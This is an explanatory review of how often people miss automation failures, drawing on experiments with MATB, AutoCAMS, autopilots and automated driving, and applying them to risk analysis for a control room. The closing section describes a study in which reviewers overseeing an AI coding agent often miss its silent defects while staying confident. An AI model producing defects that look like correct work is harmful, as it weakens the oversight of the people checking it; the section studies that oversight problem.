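In the 1993 experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, the effect of load depended on whether the automation's reliability was constant or alternating. People who only had to supervise the gauges caught nearly every failure. Adding two tasks raised the omission probability to 67% when reliability was constant but to only 18% when it alternated, so the estimated effect of load could be more than 60 percentage points or less than 20. The comparison is also between two experiments, and the gauges-only group made too few errors to give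 a reliable odds ratio. If that group had missed 5% of failures, for example, the odds ratio would be about 39 with constant reliability and about four with alternating reliability.

A NASA study of self-efficacy, a person's confidence in their ability to do a task, provides some further evidence that tracking takes attention away from the gauges. Prinzel let 30 participants hand the tracking task to the computer when it became difficult. Of those with low self-efficacy, 87% did so, while nobody with high self-efficacy did. During the difficult periods, the less confident group supervised the gauges better than the more confident group, although it had done worse overall. However, participants chose whether to hand over the task, and the two groups already differed in confidence, so this evidence is weaker than results from randomly assigning people to one task or three.

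In the experiment by Foroughi and colleagues, 66% of people overlooked the system's single miss even though they had no tracking or fuel task, so competing tasks are not the only thing that matters. Watching three feeds may amount to doing three tasks, or the long wait for a failure may impair detection as much as competing work does.

### How much constant reliability matters

The 1993 omission probabilities were 67% under constant reliability and 18% under alternating reliability, a difference of 49 percentage points and a ratio of 3.7. The corresponding odds of a miss were about 2 to 1 and about 1 to 4.6, so the odds ratio is about nine.

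In the larger 2007 experiment, the difference is only 18 points, the ratio is 1.4 and the odds ratio is about two. The two experiments disagree by more than their uncertainty can explain, since the intervals for the difference, roughly 34 to 64 points in 1993 and 9 to 28 in 2007, don't overlap.

Prinzel's self-efficacy study can help to decide between them, though it takes some arithmetic. Prinzel reported a sensitivity score, *A'*, instead of a detection rate, and defined it as

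*A'* = (hit rate + 1 − false alarm rate)/2

The omission probability is one minus the hit rate. This equals 2 − 2*A'* minus the false alarm rate, so it can't exceed 2 − 2*A'*. *A'* averaged 0.772 under constant reliability and 0.856 under alternating reliability, so the omission probabilities were at most 46% and 29%. If both groups had the same false alarm rate, the difference is 17 percentage points, almost the same as in 2007.

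This agreement is encouraging because a different researcher tested different people. Most of Prinzel's participants were student pilots or had a pilot's certificate, and all had taken part in earlier monitoring experiments. Prinzel also told them to focus equally on all three tasks, whereas the 1993 participants were told to concentrate on tracking and fuel. This difference may be one reason why people whose automation had constant reliability missed at most 46% of failures in Prinzel's experiment and 67% in the 1993 one.

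However, in both experiments that suggest a difference of 17 or 18 points, the alternating program failed more often than the constant one, which may explain part of the difference.

Another NASA experiment found the effect in only some people. *Research on Hazardous States of Awareness and Physiological Factors in Aerospace Operations* (Prinzel, 2002) describes how 40 people filled in a questionnaire on their potential for complacency, then did the MATB tasks with automation of constant or variable reliability. People with low scores did about equally well in both conditions. Only people with high scores who worked with constant reliability did significantly worse. Similarly, in the self-efficacy study, performance dropped only among people with low confidence who worked with constant reliability.

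In the experiment with 40 people, participants with variable reliability were also significantly worse at tracking, with an average error of 28.9 compared with 17.2 for those with constant reliability. The 1993 researchers had not found this difference. Participants with variable reliability may have paid more attention to the gauges and less to tracking. If so, the type of reliability partly determines which task people do worse, and counting only missed failures exaggerates the benefit of variable reliability. But the participants with low scores did no better on the gauges with variable reliability, so a simple trade-off between the tasks doesn't explain everyone's results.

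The effect of constant reliability has more independent evidence than the effect of task load. The original researchers and their colleagues tested it on 116 people in three experiments, Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the test elsewhere, and the two NASA experiments add 70 people. The direct comparisons of three tasks with one come from a single research group and include 64 people. The evidence on constant reliability is narrower in one way, though, because every test used MATB. It supports a difference of perhaps 15 to 20 points in that task, and nobody has shown that the effect occurs in a simulated process plant or an air traffic control task.

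The two effects also can't be added together, because constant reliability made no measurable difference when people only had the gauges to supervise. A designer who removes competing tasks may therefore also remove the problem of constant reliability, at least when failures are as frequent as they were in 1993.

### What the person and the program achieve together

An operator who misses two failures in three sounds almost useless, but the program has already dealt with most of the malfunctions. If the program handles a share *r* of malfunctions and the person catches a share *d* of the rest, the two together handle

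*r* + (1 − *r*) × *d*

A program that catches 87.5% and a person who catches 33% of what remains together catch about 92%. If the program catches 56.25%, together they catch about 71%. The table also includes the alternating programs, whose average reliability was about 72%, and the rates from 2007.

| Program | Program alone | Person misses | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993, constant high | 87.5% | 67% | 92% |
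| 1993, constant low | 56% | 67% | 71% |
| 1993, alternating | 72% | 18% | 95% |
| 2007, constant high | 87.5% | 59% | 93% |
| 2007, alternating | 72% | 41% | 88% |

On the 1993 figures, people did better with the alternating program than with one that was always good, even though the alternating program missed more than twice as many malfunctions, but on the 2007 figures they did worse. People do better with the alternating program only if they miss fewer than about 26% to 30% of its failures. The omission probability was below that range in the small 1993 experiment and well above it in the large 2007 one, so the case for deliberately varying a program's reliability depends on an effect size that later work did not reproduce.

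These totals assume that one omission probability applies to both constant programs, and Parasuraman and colleagues tested too few people to confirm that. Suppose people missed 75% of the better program's failures and 59% of the worse one's, which also averages 67%. The totals would then be 91% and 74%. The first hardly changes because the better program leaves few failures for the person to miss, but the second rises by more than three points.

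Those three points matter when comparing the totals with manual performance. According to the papers in Morrison, people without flight training detected about 75% of malfunctions during manual practice. The better program clearly improved on this, but the worse program and its supervisor together handled slightly fewer (71%).

More generally, if people detect a share *m* of malfunctions by hand, adding the program helps only when

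*r* > (*m* − *d*)/(1 − *d*)

With *m* at 75% and *d* at 33%, the program has to catch at least 63% of malfunctions. If the manual rate were 70%, the threshold would be 55%, and the worse program would just meet it. The figures are too imprecise to show whether that program reduced overall detection or just failed to improve it. The eight pilots detected 70% of malfunctions by hand and 55% of the program's failures, so their threshold is only 33%, and a mediocre program would have been more useful to them because they kept watching it.

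The manual rate also makes people look good at detecting faults by hand, because it comes from only ten minutes of practice. After two hours, they might have detected far fewer, and a weak program would then be worth having. The totals also exclude any improvement in tracking or fuel management when people no longer had to correct most of the gauge faults themselves.

When the program is 87.5% reliable, the person raises the total by only about four percentage points, whereas a perfect supervisor would raise it by 12.5. An employer who pays someone solely to catch the program's failures therefore gets about a third of the possible benefit.

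### Differences between people

A standard deviation of 17 points between people is large. The constant group of 2007 detected 41% of failures on average. If individual rates followed a bell curve with this standard deviation, about one person in six would have detected fewer than 24% of failures and about one in six more than 58%. It would be useful to identify these people in advance.

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman designed the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, a questionnaire in which people rate how far they agree with statements about everyday and professional automation. One statement, which Gawron (2019) quotes in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, is that people save time by using cash machines instead of bank tellers. The researchers analysed the answers of 139 students and found similar results with another 175.

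In the scale's first test against actual misses, Singh found a correlation of −0.42 between score and detection among high scorers. If it is based on 12 people, its 95% interval runs from about −0.80 to +0.20. If the correlation is accurate and detection rates varied as much as in the 2007 experiment, a person whose score was one standard deviation higher would have a detection rate about nine percentage points lower. Introversion and extraversion had no relationship with detection.

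The NASA experiment with 40 people found a clearer difference, but it raises doubts about what the scale measures. High scorers also tracked worse, with an average error of 30.2 compared with 16.0 for low scorers. The tracking was manual, so too much trust in a program can't directly explain this. High scorers also hadn't neglected the gauges to concentrate on the joystick. They may have been less skilled, less motivated or more easily overloaded, and they reported a higher workload.

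Their answers to other questionnaires suggest something similar. Gawron reports a correlation of 0.71 between the complacency scale and a measure of everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs, and 0.60 between the scale and a measure of how easily people get bored. The lapse and boredom measures correlated at 0.72. Among people with equally frequent lapses, the correlation between complacency potential and boredom would fall to about 0.18, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 40 people. High scores on the complacency scale in that experiment seem to reflect absent-mindedness at least as much as trust.

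Prinzel offers an explanation in which trust still plays a role. People who find it hard to divide their attention may let the program handle the gauges because they can't cope with everything at once. This fits their higher workload ratings. It does not explain why they did about as well as everyone else on the gauges when reliability varied, unless the changes in reliability somehow led them to resume a task they had given up.

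Self-efficacy may be a better predictor, because Prinzel first matched the more and less confident participants on a separate half-hour monitoring test. The less confident group was no worse at detecting faint signals when that was its only job, but its average sensitivity score with the three tasks was 0.74, compared with 0.89 for the confident group. By the same arithmetic as before, the less confident group missed at most 52% of failures and the confident group at most 22%. Poor eyesight or a general inability to concentrate is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, though 15 people per group is a small basis for choosing operators.

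The older complacency scale is also dated. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) gave 12 of its items to 475 people online and could not reproduce the four groups of related items its designers found. Treating all the items as one measure did not fit the answers well either. Some of the original statements concern video recorders and library card catalogues, which many respondents would no longer use.

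Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new items and found that they formed two almost unrelated scales, one about using automation to reduce one's workload and the other about whether automation needs watching while it runs. A person can therefore like automation and still think it needs watching. The old questionnaire mostly measures how much people like automation, since it correlated 0.54 with the first scale and 0.05 with the second.

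Only the items about watching clearly predicted how often people said they would monitor automation in imagined situations, such as riding in a self-driving car when they had a lot to do (coefficient −0.42). The researchers describe the direction of this relationship inconsistently, but the natural reading is that people who thought automation needed little attention expected to monitor it less. Those items and the predicted monitoring measure nearly the same thing. The respondents also didn't supervise any automation, so they had no failures to miss, and the new scale still needs to be tested against real omissions.

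A short trial of the job itself would probably predict misses better than either questionnaire. If people varied as much as they did in the 2007 experiment, a person's score on 12 failures would correlate at about 0.77 with their underlying detection rate in the same task. But the trial would take about an hour with a program that failed 12 times, and seeing that many failures may change how the person behaves.

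## Using the rates outside the laboratory

Risk analysts often cannot run a trial of the actual job, because the plant does not exist yet or because nobody wants to disable its alarms. They then have to use an omission probability from an experiment. Before doing so, they should establish what counts as a failure, how long the operator has to correct it, what else the operator is doing, when the operator last saw the automation fail, and whether anything or anyone else could reveal the fault.

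The rules for certifying autopilots in small aircraft show the risk of borrowing a figure from another setting. Testers make the autopilot fail, then wait three seconds after a pilot would have recognised the fault before letting the pilot recover, or one second on approach to landing. Beringer and Harris (1997), in *Automation in General Aviation*, cite a 1983 complaint that no study supported these delays, and a later suggestion that they came from tests of airline pilots in the 1960s.

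Beringer and Harris, of the US Federal Aviation Administration, tested the kind of pilot the rules are meant to protect. In their first experiment, 29 pilots flew a simulated light aircraft, and at one point the autopilot began to roll it at six degrees a second. For an obvious fault like this, testers usually allow four seconds, one to notice and three to act. The 18 pilots who switched the autopilot off without trying to override it first took an average of 5.9 seconds, while the ten who tried to override it first took 26.

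### A silent alarm in a control room

Suppose a tank supplies cooling water to a pump, and the tank starts to leak. A float switch should set off an alarm when the level drops, but the switch has stuck, so the alarm stays silent. A separate sensor still measures the level correctly, and the operator can see its reading by opening a trend page. The pump will run dry eight minutes after the leak begins. The operator works alone, is also answering radio calls and issuing work permits, and has not known this alarm to fail in three years.

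The closest experiment is Bahner and colleagues' AutoCAMS study, at the point where the automation first failed to raise an alarm for a fault. The students in it also supervised a process plant, had two side tasks, and had to open a reading to see that something was wrong. Among those who had only been warned about failures, 80% missed the fault (95% interval 49% to 94%).

The most dependable MATB figure, about 60%, comes from far more people but fits the case less well, because those participants had ten seconds to respond and the program had already failed many times. The three-task group in Molloy and Parasuraman's single-failure experiment had a miss rate of 42%, so the true figure could lie below the AutoCAMS interval.

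### Time to recover

Many real faults develop over minutes, which should give the operator more chances to catch them. The benefit is hard to calculate because operators may not look at the right reading, or may not recognise the fault when they do. The AutoCAMS students missed alarms even though they opened a reading about every four seconds. A calculation that assumes every look catches the fault gives a miss rate too low to be credible. If people look at the gauges at random moments and miss 60% of faults that last ten seconds, they look about every 20 seconds on average, and would have a one in 40 billion chance of missing a fault that lasts eight minutes.

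Response times are more useful than a single miss rate here, because the analyst can apply a different deadline to them. In their second experiment, Beringer and Harris gave 24 pilots faults that developed at different speeds:

| Fault | Median time | Slowest pilot | Would miss a ten-second deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot rolls the aircraft at 12–15 degrees a second | 3.1 s | 4.9 s | None |
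| Autopilot slowly lowers the nose | 12.5 s | 73.7 s | Half or more |
| Attitude indicator drifts and the autopilot relies on it | 34.8 s | 263 s | All |

The times for the first two faults run to the pilot's first response, and those for the third run to when the pilot recognised the general problem. When the attitude indicator, which shows whether the wings are level, drifted and showed a false bank to the right, the autopilot corrected by banking the aircraft to the left.

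With a five-minute deadline, none of these pilots would have missed any of the three faults. The omission probability for the drifting indicator could therefore be 100% or zero, depending only on the deadline. However, the aircraft's movement helped to reveal the fault. Pilots levelled the wings after about 22 seconds on average, before many had worked out what was wrong. A leaking tank produces no sign as noticeable as this until the pump runs dry.

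The extra time in the control room probably lowers the omission probability, but by an unknown amount. The AutoCAMS students may have had as much time as control room operators do.

### Failures that come years apart

Molloy and Parasuraman's students had one failure in each half-hour session, while the control-room operator has gone three years without one and is probably more likely to miss the next. Bailey and Scerbo found worse monitoring when automation was more reliable, and a first failure is often harder to catch than later ones. But the effect may level off quickly. In AutoCAMS, students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses did no worse than those who had seen five, so the operator may be little more likely to miss a failure after three years without one than after an hour.

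The first experiment by Beringer and Harris provides some evidence over longer periods. Pilots who had experienced an autopilot failure more recently responded faster to three of the four faults, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.54. These pilots may also fly more often or know their autopilots better, so the failures may not explain the whole relationship.

Some of the pilots in the second experiment had dealt with four failures in the first, nine months earlier, but they did no better than the newcomers. The benefit of having experienced a failure, which lasted at least an hour or so in AutoCAMS, may therefore fade within months. With only 24 pilots in total, though, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate benefit. An analyst should not assume that one training session with failures protects an operator for years.

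### Trained people and more realistic systems

Most of the omission probabilities come from students, and professionals might do better. The eight pilots who did the MATB tasks missed about 45% of the program's failures, compared with about 65% for people without flight training. The ratio is about 0.7, but eight pilots are a weak basis for a correction factor.

Between 1998 and 2001, Parasuraman and colleagues ran further studies for NASA with instrument-rated pilots in a general aviation simulator. The studies produced 12 publications, including a 1998 chapter on cockpit automation by Singh and colleagues and a 2001 paper by Galster and Parasuraman on ways to counter complacency in such pilots. Pilots benefited when the automation adjusted its share of the work to their workload. This suggests that task load also matters for trained people in a more realistic setting, but we can't calculate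 an omission probability from an overall benefit.

Training also does not guarantee that someone who notices a fault can deal with it. In the second experiment by Beringer and Harris, a motor ran away and pushed the aircraft's nose down. Half the pilots took some action within about six seconds, and 90% within 15 seconds. Even so, 13 of the 24 flights ended with the aircraft going too fast or about to hit the ground, because only pulling a particular circuit breaker would fix the fault. An analysis has to include the chance of choosing the wrong remedy separately, because the omission probability alone would suggest that nearly all these pilots were safe.

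The results for the same fault are a reason to assume little benefit from an extra cue until someone has tested it. A warning tone sounded for half the pilots when the motor ran away, and seven of the 13 lost flights had the tone. In the first experiment, two pilots never heard it, possibly because they had lost some high-frequency hearing.

Experiments with professional control-room staff are rarer. Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning studied nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. A relief valve stuck open, and the operators had to close another valve to stop the plant losing coolant. The researchers varied how much of the operating procedure the automation carried out. In 2020 they reported no sign that more automation made operators slower or less effective. Critics replied that the experiment was too small to support that conclusion. Jamieson and Skraaning then added data from two more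 scenarios and still found no effect.

That result casts doubt on the idea that more automation always makes failures harder to handle. But some crews never found the solution even though the same kind of fault kept returning, so the result doesn't show that professionals seldom miss failures. In Metzger and Parasuraman's study, experienced air traffic controllers also did worse with an inaccurate aid than without one.

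Drivers are a useful contrast because they have training and experience but may have nothing to do while the automation works. In 1999, Dick de Waard and colleagues had 20 people ride in a simulated car on an automated highway. When the automation failed, the driver had to take over to avoid coming dangerously close to the vehicle ahead. Half of the participants did not respond (95% interval roughly 30% to 70%), according to *Automatisch rijden*, de Waard's presentation on automated driving.

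Some of these drivers may have noticed the danger and expected the car to deal with it. Participants gave this ride the highest risk ratings, which would be odd if half of them had seen nothing unusual. The 50% is therefore the share who failed to act, and the share who failed to notice could be lower. A control-room analyst may care only about whether people act, but the remedy depends on why they didn't. A clearer display would help people who had not noticed, while people who noticed and waited would need to know that the system could not recover by itself.

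More recent work suggests that drivers still have this difficulty. Psychologists at Macquarie University found that people using automated driving overestimated how ready they were to respond, and recognised hazards more slowly than people driving by hand (Downes, 2025, *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*).

### A range for the control room

The differences between the control room and the AutoCAMS test pull in opposite directions:

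| Difference from the AutoCAMS test | Likely effect on the omission probability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Eight minutes to act | Lower, if students had less time | Moderate |
| Three years without a known failure | Higher | Moderate |
| Experienced operator | Lower | Moderate |
| Radio calls and permits instead of two minor tasks | Higher | Fairly high |
| A real plant, with real consequences | Lower | Low |
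| No other alarm and no colleague | None, since the students also worked alone | High |

Multiplying the lower limit of the AutoCAMS interval, 49%, by the pilots' ratio of 0.7 gives 34%. Allowing for the extra time lowers this to about 30%. The upper limit stays close to the AutoCAMS limit of 94%, because the heavier workload and the long period without failures could cancel out the operator's advantages. A reasonable range is therefore 30% to 90%. This range is a judgement, and another analyst could defend a lower limit of 20%.

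A range this wide can still be useful. Suppose the tank leaks 50 times a year and the alarm fails to sound for one leak in 1,000. The operator then faces a leak with no alarm once every 20 years on average. The pump runs dry about once in 22 years if the omission probability is 90% and about once in 67 years if it is 30%, a threefold difference. A second alarm that failed for only one in ten of the leaks that the first one missed would reduce the risk tenfold, so the argument for installing it hardly depends on where in the range the operator falls. The first alarm's failure rate may also be uncertain by more than a factor of three.

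Adding a colleague helps less than it might seem. If two people each miss 60% of silent leaks for unrelated reasons, 36% go unnoticed by both. If they miss the same leaks because neither opens the trend page, 60% still go unnoticed. They may do even worse if each leaves the checking to the other.

### What counts as an automation failure

The range applies only because the level sensor still works. If the alarm and the trend page shared one faulty sensor, the operator could open the right page, read it carefully and see a normal level. The omission probability would be close to 100% unless another instrument revealed the leak.

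Skraaning and Jamieson argue in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that researchers have neglected cases like this. Narrow definitions of automation failure cover little more than a function that suddenly stops working, while broad ones take in so much that they explain little. After reviewing three aviation events, Skraaning and Jamieson proposed three kinds of automation failure:

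- In an elementary failure, part of the automation itself breaks, as when the alarm's power supply fails.
- In a systemic failure, the automation may work as designed but receive false data, or meet conditions its designers did not plan for. When a Turkish Airlines flight crashed near Amsterdam in 2009, a faulty altimeter had led the automatic throttle to cut the engines' power too early.
- In an interaction breakdown, the design misleads the people using it, for example by hiding which mode the automation is in.

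This use of "automation failure" is broader than in the MATB and AutoCAMS experiments. Nearly all the omission probabilities from those experiments are for failures with no apparent cause.

The journal also printed 15 commentaries on the article. In one, Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of automated driving and sorted 93 failure events using the new categories. In 82 of those events, the automation entered an unexpected or hidden mode. Only two studies used a systemic failure. These results support the complaint about lack of variety but contradict Skraaning and Jamieson's impression that researchers mostly study sudden losses of a function.

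Several commentators wanted a different scheme. In *Framing Automation and Human Error* (2024), Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues proposed a complementary classification based on the skills, rules and knowledge that people use in their work. Mumaw argued in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) that human factors specialists should concentrate on how the interface shows what the automation is doing, whether or not anything has failed. For the leaking tank, they would ask why an alarm that has failed silently looks the same as a working one.

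Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, places failures within a larger system of several people and machines. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, discusses how the concept of automation failure becomes harder to apply as the system's boundaries widen, and sees benefits in allowing more than one definition.

Skraaning and Jamieson revised their list to include many of the suggestions, but resisted making it much broader. They wanted categories that experimenters could turn into realistic scenarios, and a category that covered every bad outcome would do little to help with that. They also pointed out that no commentary had defended the usual laboratory failures as representative of real ones.

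One commentator, an air traffic control researcher, admitted that his own experiments had this weakness. Participants meet a fixed number of failures at random, so they can learn only how often the automation fails, while real operators can often learn when it fails. An operator who knows that float switches tend to stick after maintenance can check the trend page more often that week, and might miss fewer failures than the laboratory rates suggest.

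The classification works well as a checklist for the first question an analyst has to settle. Analysts cannot yet use it to decide how much to adjust a rate, because nobody has measured how often people miss each kind of failure under otherwise similar conditions. Some results suggest the differences could be large. In a driving-simulator study from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, 43% of drivers crashed when their adaptive cruise control braked too weakly, compared with 14% when it did not brake at all. A partial failure may look like normal operation for longer. Beringer and Harris's pilots took longest to diagnose the drifting attitude indicator, which fed false data to a working autopilot, but that fault also developed slowly.

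### People who monitor AI systems

A company that asks employees to check the work of AI systems also needs to know how often they will miss errors. Omission probabilities comparable to those from MATB are hard to find for people who watch an AI system for rare errors while doing other work. Recent experiments mostly measure something else.

Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, analysed results from 50 people who rode in a simulated automated car on four short drives. On each drive the car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely, and on two of the four it gave no warning. Before the drives, 74% of participants agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle, but only 28% agreed afterwards. Trust was also lower after the drives without a warning.

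The paper reports trust ratings but not how many drivers failed to take over, so it provides no omission probability. The fall in trust suggests that many participants noticed something wrong, since Foroughi and colleagues had found that trust rose among people who missed a failure. But these drivers had practised responding to a warning and then met a failure about every five minutes, so they are a poor model for someone whose car fails once in several years.

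Tan and colleagues measured when people reported a decline in an aid's reliability, not how many of its errors they missed. Someone could catch every error without reporting a decline, or miss most of them and still report one.

The closest result comes from software development. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an AI coding agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced silent defects, which gave no sign of a problem. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent did one task correctly in between.

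If these results were independent, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 3% of the time by chance. They may not be fully independent, because the same person could contribute more than one. The researchers call the evidence suggestive. The 95% interval for the share of defects left unresolved is roughly 31% to 69% immediately after a visible failure and 62% to 98% after a correct task.

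These shares are not quite omission probabilities either, because a participant who noticed a defect but did not manage to fix it counts as leaving it unresolved. The chance of not noticing could therefore be lower. The difference between noticing and fixing may matter more for code than for a MATB gauge, which anyone could correct by pressing a key.

The benefit of seeing a failure seems to have faded much faster than in AutoCAMS, where it remained after nine correctly handled faults. The AutoCAMS students knew from their training that the aid could fail silently. A visible failure in a coding task may teach people only that the agent sometimes fails visibly. That would fit the AutoCAMS finding that missed alarms in training did not make students check diagnoses more carefully.

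Confidence was a poor guide to whether someone had missed a defect. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants were often highly confident after missing one, and remained so after seeing the outcome of the previous round. Those who found a defect tended to spend longer on the task and pause their typing more, though they may have slowed down because they had already noticed a problem.

An analyst could use these results as a rough starting point for estimating how often code reviewers miss a coding agent's errors, and would need to ask the same questions as for the control room. The most important is probably how recently the reviewer saw the agent fail. A company that used the 50% figure would be assuming that its reviewers had always just seen a failure, but most of their reviews would follow work that looked fine.
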